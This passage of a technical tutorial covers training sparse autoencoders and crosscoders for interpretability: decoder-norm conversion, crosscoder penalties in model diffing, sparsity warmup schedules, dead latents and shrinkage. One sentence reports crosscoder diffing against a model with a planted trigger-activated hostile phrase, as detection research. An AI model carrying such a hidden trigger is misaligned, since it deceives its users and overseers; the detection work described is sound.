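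w_i → r_i w_i,  b_i → r_i b_i,  d_i → d_i / r_i

The decoder bias stays the same. Each activation becomes r_i f_i, the length of the latent's contribution, and the reconstruction does not change. A column of length zero needs separate handling, since the last step would divide by zero.

With JumpReLU, the threshold must change too:

θ_i → r_i θ_i

The original latent is active when its pre-activation z_i exceeds θ_i. Conversion changes the pre-activation to r_i z_i, so the threshold must become r_i θ_i to keep the latent active on the same inputs. If the code stores the logarithm of the threshold, it should add ln r_i to the stored value.

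Leaving the threshold θ alone changes which latents are active. Suppose θ = 1, the decoder column has length 2 and the pre-activation is 0.8, so the latent is off. Conversion raises the pre-activation to 1.6, which exceeds the threshold, and the latent wrongly adds a vector of length 1.6. A latent can also wrongly switch off. If the column has length 0.5 and the pre-activation is 1.5, the latent should add a vector of length 0.75, but conversion lowers the pre-activation to 0.75, which is below the threshold.

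Anthropic's January 2025 update introduces JumpReLU thresholds but leaves them out of its conversion, which lists only the encoder weights, encoder biases, decoder weights and decoder bias. The omission may be only in the write-up, since the list is identical to the one from April 2024, when the autoencoders used ReLU and had no thresholds. The update does scale the threshold correctly in its extra loss term for inactive latents, which multiplies the gap between threshold and activation by ‖d_i‖ and so measures the threshold as r_i θ_i.

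Outsiders have little to work from besides the formulas. The forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* notes that the update came without sample code or benchmarks. The post also announces support for the method in SAELens, but the SAELens training guide gives only the settings, not a conversion procedure. A simple way to test a conversion in any library is to run one batch through the original and converted versions. L0 and the reconstructions should match, apart from rounding.

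In TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, rescaling latents by different factors can change their ranking, and therefore which latents the model selects. Conversion preserves the selection if the model ranked latents by f_i‖d_i‖ during training, but not in general if it ranked them by raw f_i. A single BatchTopK threshold θ on raw activations must also become a separate threshold, r_i θ, for each latent.

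### Latents with several decoders

Some architectures give each latent more than one decoder column. In Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the architecture is a crosscoder, which encodes activations from several layers or models into one code and reconstructs each of them with its own decoder. If latent i has columns d_i^1, …, d_i^K, there are two natural ways to measure its length:

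- **Sum of lengths:** ‖d_i^1‖ + … + ‖d_i^K‖
- **Joined length:** √(‖d_i^1‖² + … + ‖d_i^K‖²), the length of the single vector made by placing all the columns end to end

Both measures close the loophole, because multiplying all the columns by c also multiplies each measure by c. Fixing each column at length one would not work here, because the columns' relative lengths indicate how much a latent matters to each layer or model.

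The sum penalizes sharing a latent across layers more than the joined length does. A latent with K equally long columns gets K times the penalty of a latent with one such column under the sum, but only √K times the penalty under the joined length. For 18 layers, the factors are 18 and 4.2. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, which made the loss of a crosscoder on an 18-layer model comparable with the total loss of 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, but it needed about twice the training compute to match the separate autoencoders' loss. They think the joined length may be preferable when neither this comparability nor finding layer-specific latents matters, because it gives a better tradeoff between error and the number of active latents across the whole model.

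The same choice arises in cross-layer transcoders, which Lindsey and colleagues tested in preliminary experiments. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer model, a first-layer latent has 18 decoder columns and a last-layer latent has one. Penalizing the sum of the column lengths therefore discourages early latents from writing to many layers much more strongly than penalizing the length of the concatenated columns does.

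Crosscoders are also sensitive to the decoder's starting length. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used 0.08 and reports that training crosscoders across layers was "quite sensitive" to this value. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, started an L1 crosscoder at 0.05 and a BatchTopK crosscoder at 1.0, and found the choice crucial for convergence. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, their BatchTopK crosscoder needed 0.3. BatchTopK probably tolerates a greater starting length because it allows only k active latents per input on average, while an L1 crosscoder starts with about half its latents active.

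### When shared latents look specific to one model

Researchers also use crosscoders for model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. They train one crosscoder on a base model and its fine-tuned version, then compare each latent's two column lengths. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet with one million latents, which fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, most not immediately interpretable. The *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384 latents.

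A latent with a base column of length zero does not necessarily represent something that fine-tuning added, though that is the natural reading. Minder and colleagues show that weighting the penalty by the sum of lengths can produce such latents even when the base model has the feature, and they identify two mechanisms.

In "complete shrinkage", the penalty removes a contribution that is real but small. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 6 to the chat model's activations and one of length 2 to the base model's, on every input where it occurs, and let λ = 5. Under the sum, each contribution shrinks separately by λ/2 = 2.5 and stops at zero. Under the joined length, the combined vector shrinks by 2.5 and keeps its direction:

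| | Chat contribution | Base contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 6 | 2 |
| Sum of lengths | 3.5 | 0 |
| Joined length | 3.63 | 1.21 |

Weighting the penalty by the sum of the decoder lengths can make a feature that is three times stronger in the chat model appear to exist only there, while weighting it by the length of the joined decoder vectors preserves the 3 to 1 ratio.

In "latent decoupling", two latents replace one shared latent. A shared latent with activation α and two unit columns has a summed penalty of 2α. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation α and one unit column, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the same vectors. The L1 crosscoder's loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, even though the pair has an L0 of 2 instead of 1. Under the joined length, the shared latent's penalty would be only 1.41α.

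To find out how common this is, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. For each apparently chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's reconstruction error. They then find the multiple that best fits the chat model's reconstruction error when that latent is left out, and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near zero means that the latent explains almost nothing the base reconstruction missed. The feature in the table would score 2/6 = 0.33, which is too high to count as chat-specific under their cut-off of 0.2. A second ratio, computed on the reconstructions instead of the errors, detects decoupling.

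They trained both types of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. Sorted by relative column length, the main groups were:

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the Latent Scaling test, while most of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose columns pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Not all of these pairs are artefacts, since about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, and the two models may use the same direction for a feature but at different times.

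BatchTopK has no penalty on decoder column length. The two-model version ranks latents by activation times the sum of their two column lengths and keeps the largest values across the batch. A shared latent takes one place in the budget and a decoupled pair takes two, which favours sharing. Ranking by the length of the two columns joined together brought no improvement. Ranking separately for each model produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling, and no more of the latents passed the test.

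The difference also appears in the models' behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. From each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents with the largest relative length difference and split them in half by the size of that difference. For BatchTopK, the half with the larger differences closed 50% of the gap over the first nine response tokens they measured, against 6% for the other half. For L1, the half with the smaller differences did better. With all latents included, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured a similar amount of the behavioural difference, but its column lengths were a poor guide to which latents carried it.

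This comparison changes both the activation rule and the penalty, so it does not show how an L1 crosscoder with joined lengths would perform. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that computing the length over both models together does not produce model-exclusive latents. Joining the lengths therefore avoids the false positives, but it also removes the clear groups that made the sum attractive for model diffing.

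Mishra-Sharma and colleagues keep the sum and offer another explanation for why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces error in two models, so when latents are scarce it offers twice the net benefit. An exclusive latent therefore has to be active more often to be worth including, and it may achieve this by combining several unrelated features. In their synthetic data, exclusive latents were unusually active when there were 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when there were 4,096 latents for 450 true features.

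Their remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, give each the same decoder column for both models, and set their penalty coefficient at 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual value. These latents absorb much of the variation common to both models. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat a hostile phrase in response to a trigger, most of the remaining exclusive latents were interpretable and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. The shared latents reduce the competition for latents, but the summed penalty still applies to all the others, so a small contribution to one model can shrink to zero.

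## Phasing in the sparsity penalty

Most recipes with a sparsity term start training with λ at zero and raise it gradually, whichever rule they use for decoder norms. Decoder columns begin in random directions, which explain so little of any input that the full penalty would outweigh their contribution to reconstruction. If the penalty shuts off a ReLU latent at this stage, the latent may never get the gradient it needs to find a better direction.

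### Why the full penalty hurts an untrained dictionary

When the initial reconstruction is close to zero, the residual x − x̂ is roughly x. This is true in the example run if the columns start at length 0.1, because the expected reconstruction is then only 0.036x. With a residual of roughly x, a latent acting alone lowers the loss only on inputs whose dot product with its unit column exceeds λ/2, as explained in the section on scaling the data. Under the norm-weighted penalty, the same condition applies to the dot product with the column's direction.

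Suppose the data is isotropic, meaning that inputs point equally often in every direction, and every input has norm 48. The dot product of an input with a random unit column is then nearly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 48/√2,304 = 1. The table gives the share of inputs on which a latent would lower the loss, and what that share means for a batch of 4,096 inputs and a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

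| λ | Dot product needed | Share of inputs | Inputs per batch, for one latent | Latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 1,264 | 5,055 |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 650 | 2,599 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 25 | 102 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.00003% | 0.001 | 0.005 |

At λ = 10, an untrained latent would lower the loss on about one input in 3.5 million, or once in 850 batches. After training, a latent can lower the loss whenever a feature aligned with its column is large enough. If an input is the sum of 50 perpendicular features of equal size, each has size 48/√50 = 6.8, which is large enough at both λ = 5 and λ = 10. Latents can therefore still lower the loss at the final λ once their columns align with features.

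If the sparsity penalty is high at the start of training, gradient descent can switch off good latents along with bad ones. With zero biases, and encoder rows that point the same way as their decoder columns, each latent starts out active on about half the inputs. Its average dot product on those inputs is 0.8, so the gradient for its encoder bias is proportional to λ − 1.6. The update raises the bias when λ is below 1.6, making the latent active more often, and lowers it when λ is above 1.6. A run that starts at λ = 5 therefore begins by switching typical latents off, whereas a run that reaches 5 over 6,000 steps keeps λ below 1.6 for about the first 1,900.

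*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), which used small image datasets, described a similar failure in which a low k in the first few epochs greedily assigns hidden units to groups of training cases. Later epochs keep selecting and reinforcing the same units, while the others get no gradient. The paper's remedy was to start at k = 100 and lower k linearly to 15 over the first half of training.

### What the calculation assumes

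The figures above are for each latent alone and apply only to the first steps. Once some latents reconstruct part of the input, the residual is smaller and no longer points in the same direction as x.

The average share at λ = 5 stays at 0.6% even if the data isn't isotropic, because for any fixed input of norm 48, the dot product with a randomly drawn unit column has a standard deviation of 1. But the shape of the data determines how unevenly latents share those inputs. Suppose half of every input's squared norm comes from one constant vector. A column whose dot product with that vector is two standard deviations above zero then exceeds the threshold at λ = 5 on 6% of inputs, while a column two standard deviations below zero exceeds it on about one input in 60 million.

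The decoder bias can absorb such a constant vector, and in recipes that subtract b_dec before encoding, this also evens out the latents. But each coordinate of the constant vector in this example has a typical size of 0.7, and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, Adam needs at least 14,000 steps to reach that size from zero. Initializing b_dec to the mean of the data would avoid this delay.

Real activations do have such irregularities, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links them to dead latents. It also finds that latents that were dead only because TopK did not select them revived within about 200,000 steps. Those with negative pre-activations, which ReLU sets to zero, were still declining in number 1.8 million steps later, and they never revived if the bias was frozen. The example run has 120,000 steps, so preventing these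 deaths is safer than waiting for recovery.

### Linear warmup and its published lengths

The usual schedule is a straight line followed by a constant:

λ(t) = λ_final × min(1, t/T)

Here t is the training step and T is the number of warmup steps. With λ_final = 5 and T = 6,000, λ is 2.5 at step 3,000 and stays at 5 from step 6,000 on.

Published values of T vary widely. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use 10,000 steps in runs of 8 billion tokens. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that trains several types of autoencoder under matched conditions, uses 5,000 steps for those with a sparsity penalty. Anthropic previously raised λ over the first 5% of the run, but in its January 2025 recipe it raises λ over the whole run. The last column of the table converts each recipe's share of training into a number of steps in the 120,000-step example run.

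| Recipe | Published warmup | Share of its run | Steps in the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 10,000 of 1.95 million steps | 0.5% | 610 |
| *SAEBench* | 5,000 of 244,000 steps | 2% | 2,460 |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | First 5% | 5% | 6,000 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, L1 runs | First third | 33% | 40,000 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Whole run | 100% | 120,000 |

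The 5% figure probably spread through software. The sample L1 run in the SAELens documentation warms up the penalty over 1,500 of 30,000 steps, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) used the same numbers for a JumpReLU autoencoder. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which also trained with SAELens, warmed up the penalty over 5,000 of 100,000 steps.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also uses whole-run warmup, raising λ from 0 to 10 for one type of transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input.

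Some recipes use other schedules. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity regulariser to TopK autoencoders only after 10 of 50 epochs, so that the models first learn a useful reconstruction. The same share of the example run would be 24,000 steps. In TopK models without a penalty, k can follow a schedule. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) lowers k from 128 to 16 over 10,000 steps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lowers it from 256 to 32 along a power-law curve between steps 1,500 and 10,000 of a 15,000-step run.

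### Fixed step counts in shorter runs

Copying a step count into a run of a different length changes the share of training spent increasing λ. A 10,000-step warmup takes up 0.5% of an 8-billion-token run, 8% of the example run, and a third of a 30,000-step run. In an 8,000-step pilot, λ would reach only 80% of its intended value, so the pilot's L0 would be a poor guide to the full run's L0 at the intended λ.

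In practice, the warmup can take up much of a short training run. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trained JumpReLU autoencoders on medical text, used a 5,000-step warmup in runs of 49 million tokens. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the warmup took up 42% of each run.

Using a fixed share avoids such accidents, but it isn't obviously the right rule either. Columns need to move a certain amount to find useful directions, and that amount does not grow with the length of training. Under Adam, the learning rate summed over the warmup steps gives a rough upper limit on how far each coordinate can move. *SAEBench* and *Self-Ablating Transformers* both warm up λ for 5,000 steps, but *SAEBench* uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and *Self-Ablating Transformers* uses 10⁻⁵. The sums are about 1.35 and 0.05, so the limit is 27 times higher in *SAEBench*. For scale, a typical coordinate of a unit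 column in the example run is 0.021.

Warming up the learning rate reduces how far the columns can move while λ is small. *Multilingual Steering by Design* raises both the learning rate and λ over the first 1,500 steps, and *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) raises the learning rate and the regularisers over the first 1,000. If the learning rate and λ both rise linearly from zero over the same period, then while λ is below half its final value, the columns can move only a quarter as far as they could at a constant learning rate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid most of this loss by warming up the learning rate over 1,000 steps and λ over 10,000.

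### When λ rises while the learning rate falls

A long warmup also overlaps with the end of training, when most recipes lower the learning rate. In Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, λ rises linearly over the whole run, while the learning rate stays constant for the first 80% and then falls linearly to zero. λ therefore reaches 80% of its final value just as the decay begins. With the peak learning rate and the run length both set to 1, the learning rate sums to 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9, of which 0.1 comes during the decay. So only 0.1/0.9 ≈ 11% of the summed learning rate is applied while λ is above 80% of its final value.

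The same calculation for other schedules gives these shares:

| λ warmup | Learning-rate decay | Above 50% of final λ | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | Linear, last 20% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| First third | Linear, last third | 80% | 68% | 64% |
| Whole run | Linear, last 20% | 44% | 11% | 3% |
| Whole run | Cosine to zero | 18% | 1% | 0.2% |

The last row approximates the schedule in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), without its 500-step learning rate warmup. In this schedule, λ reaches its highest values when the parameters can barely change.

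Such a run may end before the latents have finished adjusting to the full penalty. Some latents improve reconstruction enough to offset their penalty at 80% of the final λ but not at 100%. They have little time to switch off, and the other latents then have little time to take over their share of the reconstruction. Rare latents are most affected. The last 20% of the example run contains about 98 million tokens, so a latent that is active on one token in a million gets about 98 chances to adjust, while the learning rate keeps falling.

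There are also good reasons to expect the schedule to work. In the example run, 11% of the summed learning rate equals 12,000 steps at the full rate, twice the length of the 5% warmup. λ also changes slowly enough for the autoencoder to follow it. For example, with an L1 penalty, the best encoder bias for a latent acting alone, with a unit-norm decoder column and a matching encoder row, is −λ/2. If λ rises to 5 over 120,000 steps, this bias has to fall by 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per step, and Adam can make steps of that size at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The bias starts to lag only when the learning rate drops below 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, around step 110,000. By the end it is about 0.1 too high, compared with a total shift of 2.5.

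That is the favourable case, because noisy gradients make Adam's steps smaller than the learning rate. Anthropic's recipe lets the biases move further, with a default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and its tanh penalty has very little gradient for latents that are already strongly active.

If the autoencoder does lag behind λ, it will probably end with a higher L0 and a lower error than long training at the final λ would give. It isn't necessarily worse, because it may lie on the same frontier, at the point a slightly smaller λ would give. But a λ of 5 would then have a different effect after a short warmup than after one that lasts the whole run, so a researcher who changes the schedule should retune λ before comparing results.

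### Does warmup prevent dead latents?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso address warmup most directly. They trained L1 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and had no problem with dead latents "as long as the L1 coefficient is linearly warmed up". The wording suggests that they saw trouble without warmup, but they give no results for an L1 run that starts at full λ. SAELens also recommends raising the L1 penalty slowly to avoid dead latents, but presents no experiment to support this.

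In the same benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders with no warmup and saw few dead latents. This looks like evidence that warmup is unnecessary, but two details weaken it:

- The starting penalty was mild. An L0 penalty of λ is worth paying when the dot product exceeds √λ, and they started at λ = 1. Their data have a mean norm of 28 in 768 dimensions, so a random column again has a standard deviation of about 1 and passes on 16% of inputs. An automatic controller then adjusted λ by at most 0.03% per step, so doubling it took at least 2,300 steps.
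- An L0 penalty gives no gradient to the encoder weights and biases. It acts only on the thresholds, so it cannot push a latent's pre-activations down as L1 does.

Results from Rajamanoharan and colleagues also suggest that the type of loss matters more than the warmup for preventing dead latents. They used the same 10,000-step warmup for JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders. The JumpReLU models had few dead latents, but around 40% of latents were dead at layer 20 in Gated autoencoders with the original L1 loss, even though only their training included periodic resets of dead latents.

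Latents can also die for reasons other than an early penalty. TopK autoencoders have no λ, yet Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, by initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents and almost none with its own method, which constrains the weights during training.

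Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a deeper explanation, which no schedule for λ would address. When dictionary directions overlap strongly, a small change in the input can change the best L1 code abruptly, and an encoder with a single layer cannot follow. They add a penalty on squared activations to make the code more stable, and they give each latent its own weight w_i in the L1 term, which is large for latents that are seldom active. A latent that is quiet early on would get the maximum weight and die, so they phase the weights in with

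w_i,eff = 1 + ρ(t) (w_i − 1)

where ρ stays at 0 for a set period and then rises linearly to 1. The ordinary L1 penalty, with a weight of 1, applies from the first step. On synthetic data with strongly overlapping directions, about 41% of latents still died, while TopK lost over 95% at typical sparsity levels. Chaudhry and colleagues thus delay only the part of the penalty that singles out quiet latents, and they need no resampling.

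Anthropic's low count of dead latents cannot be credited to its whole-run warmup alone, because the January 2025 recipe includes two other safeguards. It sets each encoder bias so that a latent is initially active on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs (61% in the example run), which Anthropic considers important for avoiding dead latents. It also adds a small penalty on inactive latents, which Anthropic describes as extremely helpful.

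No published experiment appears to vary only the length or shape of λ's warmup in a sparse autoencoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) states that annealing sparsity over 5,000 steps let features form more effectively, but it also trains dead latents with an auxiliary loss and does not separate the two effects. The nearest controlled comparison comes from pruning, which removes weights from a trained language model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), any warmup of the learning rate helped, but warming up over 10% of the run worked better than warming up for longer, because with longer warmups the model became very sparse while the learning rate was still low. A cubic schedule that removed many weights early also beat a linear one at every sparsity level.

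The pruning results support the worry about changing sparsity when the learning rate is low. They are weaker evidence on how fast λ should rise at the start, because pruning begins with trained weights rather than the random ones a sparse autoencoder begins with. A suitable test on the example run would compare warmups of 0, 600, 6,000, 40,000 and 120,000 steps, with everything else fixed. Each warmup length would need runs at several values of λ, to compare frontiers rather than single points that differ in L0.

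Until someone runs that test, a 5% warmup is a reasonable default for an L1 run. It gives randomly initialized columns time to change direction and still leaves about 94% of the summed learning rate for training at the final λ.

### What to log

Each logging step should record λ, the learning rate, mean L0, normalised reconstruction error and the number of dead latents. The training loss depends on λ, so comparing losses across the warmup requires recomputing them with the final λ.

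The usual 10-million-token window for counting dead latents is too long for the start of training, because it spans 2,440 steps and a 600-step warmup ends well before that. A second count over one million tokens, or 244 steps, reveals dead latents sooner, though it also includes live latents that rarely fire.

The mechanism suggests the following signs:

| | Warmup too short | Warmup too long |
|---|---|---|
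| L0 | Collapses early, sometimes below its final value | Still falling when the learning rate starts to decay |
| Dead latents | Rise in the first few thousand steps and stay high | May rise late, as λ nears its final value |
| Reconstruction error | Stays close to 1 for a long time | Still rising near the end |

Flat curves at the end of a long warmup are weak evidence that the autoencoder has adapted to the final λ, because a learning rate near zero flattens the curves either way. A better check is to resume training from the final checkpoint for a few thousand steps, with λ fixed and a small constant learning rate. If L0 keeps falling and the error keeps rising, the autoencoder had not finished adapting to λ. The check needs both measurements because L0 can change a lot by itself. Anthropic has seen L0 differ by 30% between two training setups whose squared error and L1 differed by less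 than 1%.

When the warmup is long, plotting L0 and error against λ also gives a rough preview of the frontier from a single run, because each checkpoint approximates a finished run at a smaller λ. If L0 passes the desired value when λ is at 3, the next run can aim for a final λ of about 3 instead of 5. The earliest checkpoints are the least reliable because their columns have had the least time to train.

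## Shrinkage, and penalties that cause less of it

With a warmup and a decoder norm constraint, an L1 autoencoder can finish training with few dead latents, but its activations will still be too small because the L1 penalty also reduces the activations of latents that should be on. Statisticians know this effect, called shrinkage, from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of regression with an L1 penalty.

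### How much a latent loses

Suppose only one latent is active, its decoder column has length one, and a is the activation that would reconstruct the input best. Apart from a constant, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = a − λ/2

If a is below λ/2, this value is negative. Activations cannot be negative, so the best choice is f = 0. λ/2 is therefore both the cut-off for being active and the amount by which the penalty reduces each active latent's activation.

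An L0 penalty has a cut-off but takes nothing from the latents above it. With an L0 coefficient of λ₀, keeping the latent at full size costs λ₀, and dropping it leaves a squared error of a². Keeping it is cheaper when a exceeds √λ₀. Setting λ₀ = 6.25 gives the same cut-off of 2.5 as an L1 penalty with λ = 5:

| Best activation a | Under L1, λ = 5 | Share lost | Under L0, λ₀ = 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
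| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 83% | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 62.5% | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 25% | 10 |

A ReLU encoder with the bias of −λ/2 mentioned in the section on warmup produces the L1 column exactly.

Shrinkage can have a large effect on reconstruction. For example, an input made of 50 perpendicular features, each of size 6.8, has norm 48. At λ = 5, a perfect dictionary reconstructs each feature at size 4.3. The squared error is 50 × 2.5² = 312.5, or 14% of the input's squared norm, and all of it comes from the penalty.

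When active columns overlap, the amounts lost are no longer equal. Let D contain the active columns, G = DᵀD their dot products with one another, and **1** a vector of ones. The best activations are then

f = f_LS − (λ/2) G⁻¹ **1**

where f_LS is the least-squares solution, meaning the activations that minimise the error for that set of latents with no penalty. Two columns with a cosine similarity of 0.5 lose 1.67 each at λ = 5, and two with a similarity of −0.5 lose 5 each.

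### Why longer columns do not make up for it

Stretching d_i by a third would turn a shrunken contribution of 7.5 back into 10, but the unit-norm constraint prevents this. The column can stretch under the norm-weighted penalty, but that penalty depends only on the product f_i‖d_i‖, whose best value is a − λ/2 whatever the column's length. In the example, stretching the column removes an error of 6.25 but raises the penalty from 37.5 to 50, so the loss rises from 43.75 to 50.

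Once training is over there is no penalty to pay, and a researcher can rescale the latents freely.

### Measuring it

A simple test asks what single factor would improve all the reconstructions most. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call its inverse the relative reconstruction bias, γ:

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

E is the average over inputs. Dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the squared error among rescalings by a single factor. An unbiased autoencoder has γ = 1, and shrinkage makes γ smaller. For the 50-feature input above, γ = 4.3/6.8 = 0.63.

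The dot product in the denominator equals ½(E‖x̂‖² + E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²), so a training script that already logs these three averages can compute γ from them.

The ratio of output norm to input norm is a worse measure of shrinkage than γ, because even without shrinkage it falls below one when the autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the input. For example, an autoencoder with γ = 1 and a normalised error of 20% has outputs whose root-mean-square norm is √0.8 = 0.89 times that of the inputs.

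γ has a blind spot of its own. If half of each input's squared norm is a constant vector that b_dec reproduces exactly, the example's γ rises from 0.63 to 0.86 although each latent still loses 2.5. Subtracting b_dec from both x and x̂ before computing γ avoids this.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that L1 autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model had a γ below one, and that γ fell as λ increased, as the derivation predicts. Gated autoencoders, which apply the L1 penalty only to the decision about which latents are active, had a γ of about one. They found the same pattern on the larger Pythia-2.8B.

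A single γ does not show which latents have shrunk. Suppose one latent's best activation is 10 on half of its active inputs and 4 on the other half, and an L1 autoencoder shrinks these to 7.5 and 1.5. Multiplying both by the best common factor, 1.38, gives 10.4 and 2.1. This removes 69% of the squared error from shrinkage, but it overshoots on the strong inputs and leaves the weak ones at about half their proper size. Using a separate factor for each latent corrects for differences between latents, but still cannot fully correct both the strong and weak activations of the same latent.

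### Refitting a trained autoencoder

Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) is the most detailed study of such factors. They trained L1 autoencoders with 2,048 latents on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, making six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. Their training loss divides the squared error by the dimension, so each activation is predicted to shrink by 0.002 × 512/2 = 0.51.

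After training, they gave each latent a learned scale factor, dropped the sparsity penalty and trained again with different parts of the autoencoder frozen. Most of the refits that worked converged within 20 to 30 million tokens. The table shows the average improvement over the six layers. Perplexity measures how badly the language model predicts text, and the perplexity gap is how much it rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

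| Trained in the refit | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factors only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors, decoder bias and decoder columns | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Original autoencoder and loss, trained for longer | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The result in the last row rules out extra training as the explanation. The positive scale factors in the first row also keep any interpretation of a latent valid, because they change neither the latents' directions nor the inputs on which they are active.

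Results for individual layers show that the norm ratio is a poor guide to how much the full decoder refit reduces error. In the first layer, the refit raised the ratio from 0.89 to 0.98, but squared error fell by only 3%. In the last layer, the ratio was already 0.995 before the refit, and the error still fell by 12%.

Every version that trained part of the encoder greatly increased the number of active latents, as the derivation predicts, because nothing keeps the biases low in a refit without a penalty. The encoder therefore has to stay frozen, so the refit can't correct its errors. Wright and Sharkey identify one such error, regression dilution, in which noise in the input to a regression lowers the coefficient it learns. Interference from other features is noise of this kind, and no change to the decoder removes it.

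They also found that frequently active latents in the fifth layer needed larger scale factors. The one-latent derivation does not explain this, because it predicts that every latent loses the same amount however often it is active. Weakly active latents also needed larger scale factors, as expected. The correlation between log frequency and scale factor was 0.79, and 0.65 after controlling for activation strength. Overlap between columns can make losses unequal, but the overlap formula gives no general reason for frequent latents to lose more.

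A reader of the post asked whether adding λ/2 back to every active latent could replace learned scale factors. This works exactly for a latent acting alone, and turns the ReLU latent into a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of λ/2. When latents overlap, the right amount to add depends on which others are active. In the pair with a cosine similarity of 0.5, each latent loses 1.67, so adding λ/2 = 2.5 makes both too large by 0.83.

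### What a refit leaves unrepaired

Correcting shrinkage after training recovers only part of the reconstruction quality lost to the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained L1 autoencoders, then learned a scale and a shift for each latent's activation. The shift can correct the λ/2 reduction. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the L1 autoencoders and Gated ones. They conclude that the L1 autoencoders had also learned worse directions.

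Shrinkage could change the directions of the decoder columns through the residual x − x̂. If latents i and j are both active and their columns are perpendicular, the residual contains a component of length λ/2 along d_j. The gradient step for d_i adds a multiple of the residual to the column, so d_i rotates towards d_j. Columns whose latents are often active together therefore pull on each other throughout training, and rescaling them afterwards does not restore their directions.

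### Recomputing activations with the dictionary fixed

A more drastic repair keeps the decoder, discards the encoder and computes a new code for each input. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) does this with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Start with no active latents, so the residual is x − b_dec.
2. Add the latent whose column has the largest dot product with the residual.
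3. Adjust the activations of all the chosen latents to reduce the error, keep them non-negative, and recompute the residual.
4. Repeat until the code has the desired L0.

The algorithm has no L1 term, so it does not shrink the latent activations. On a one-layer language model, its codes generally preserved the model's predictions much better than the encoder's codes with the same number of active latents. The algorithm did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so its strength alone does not explain the result.

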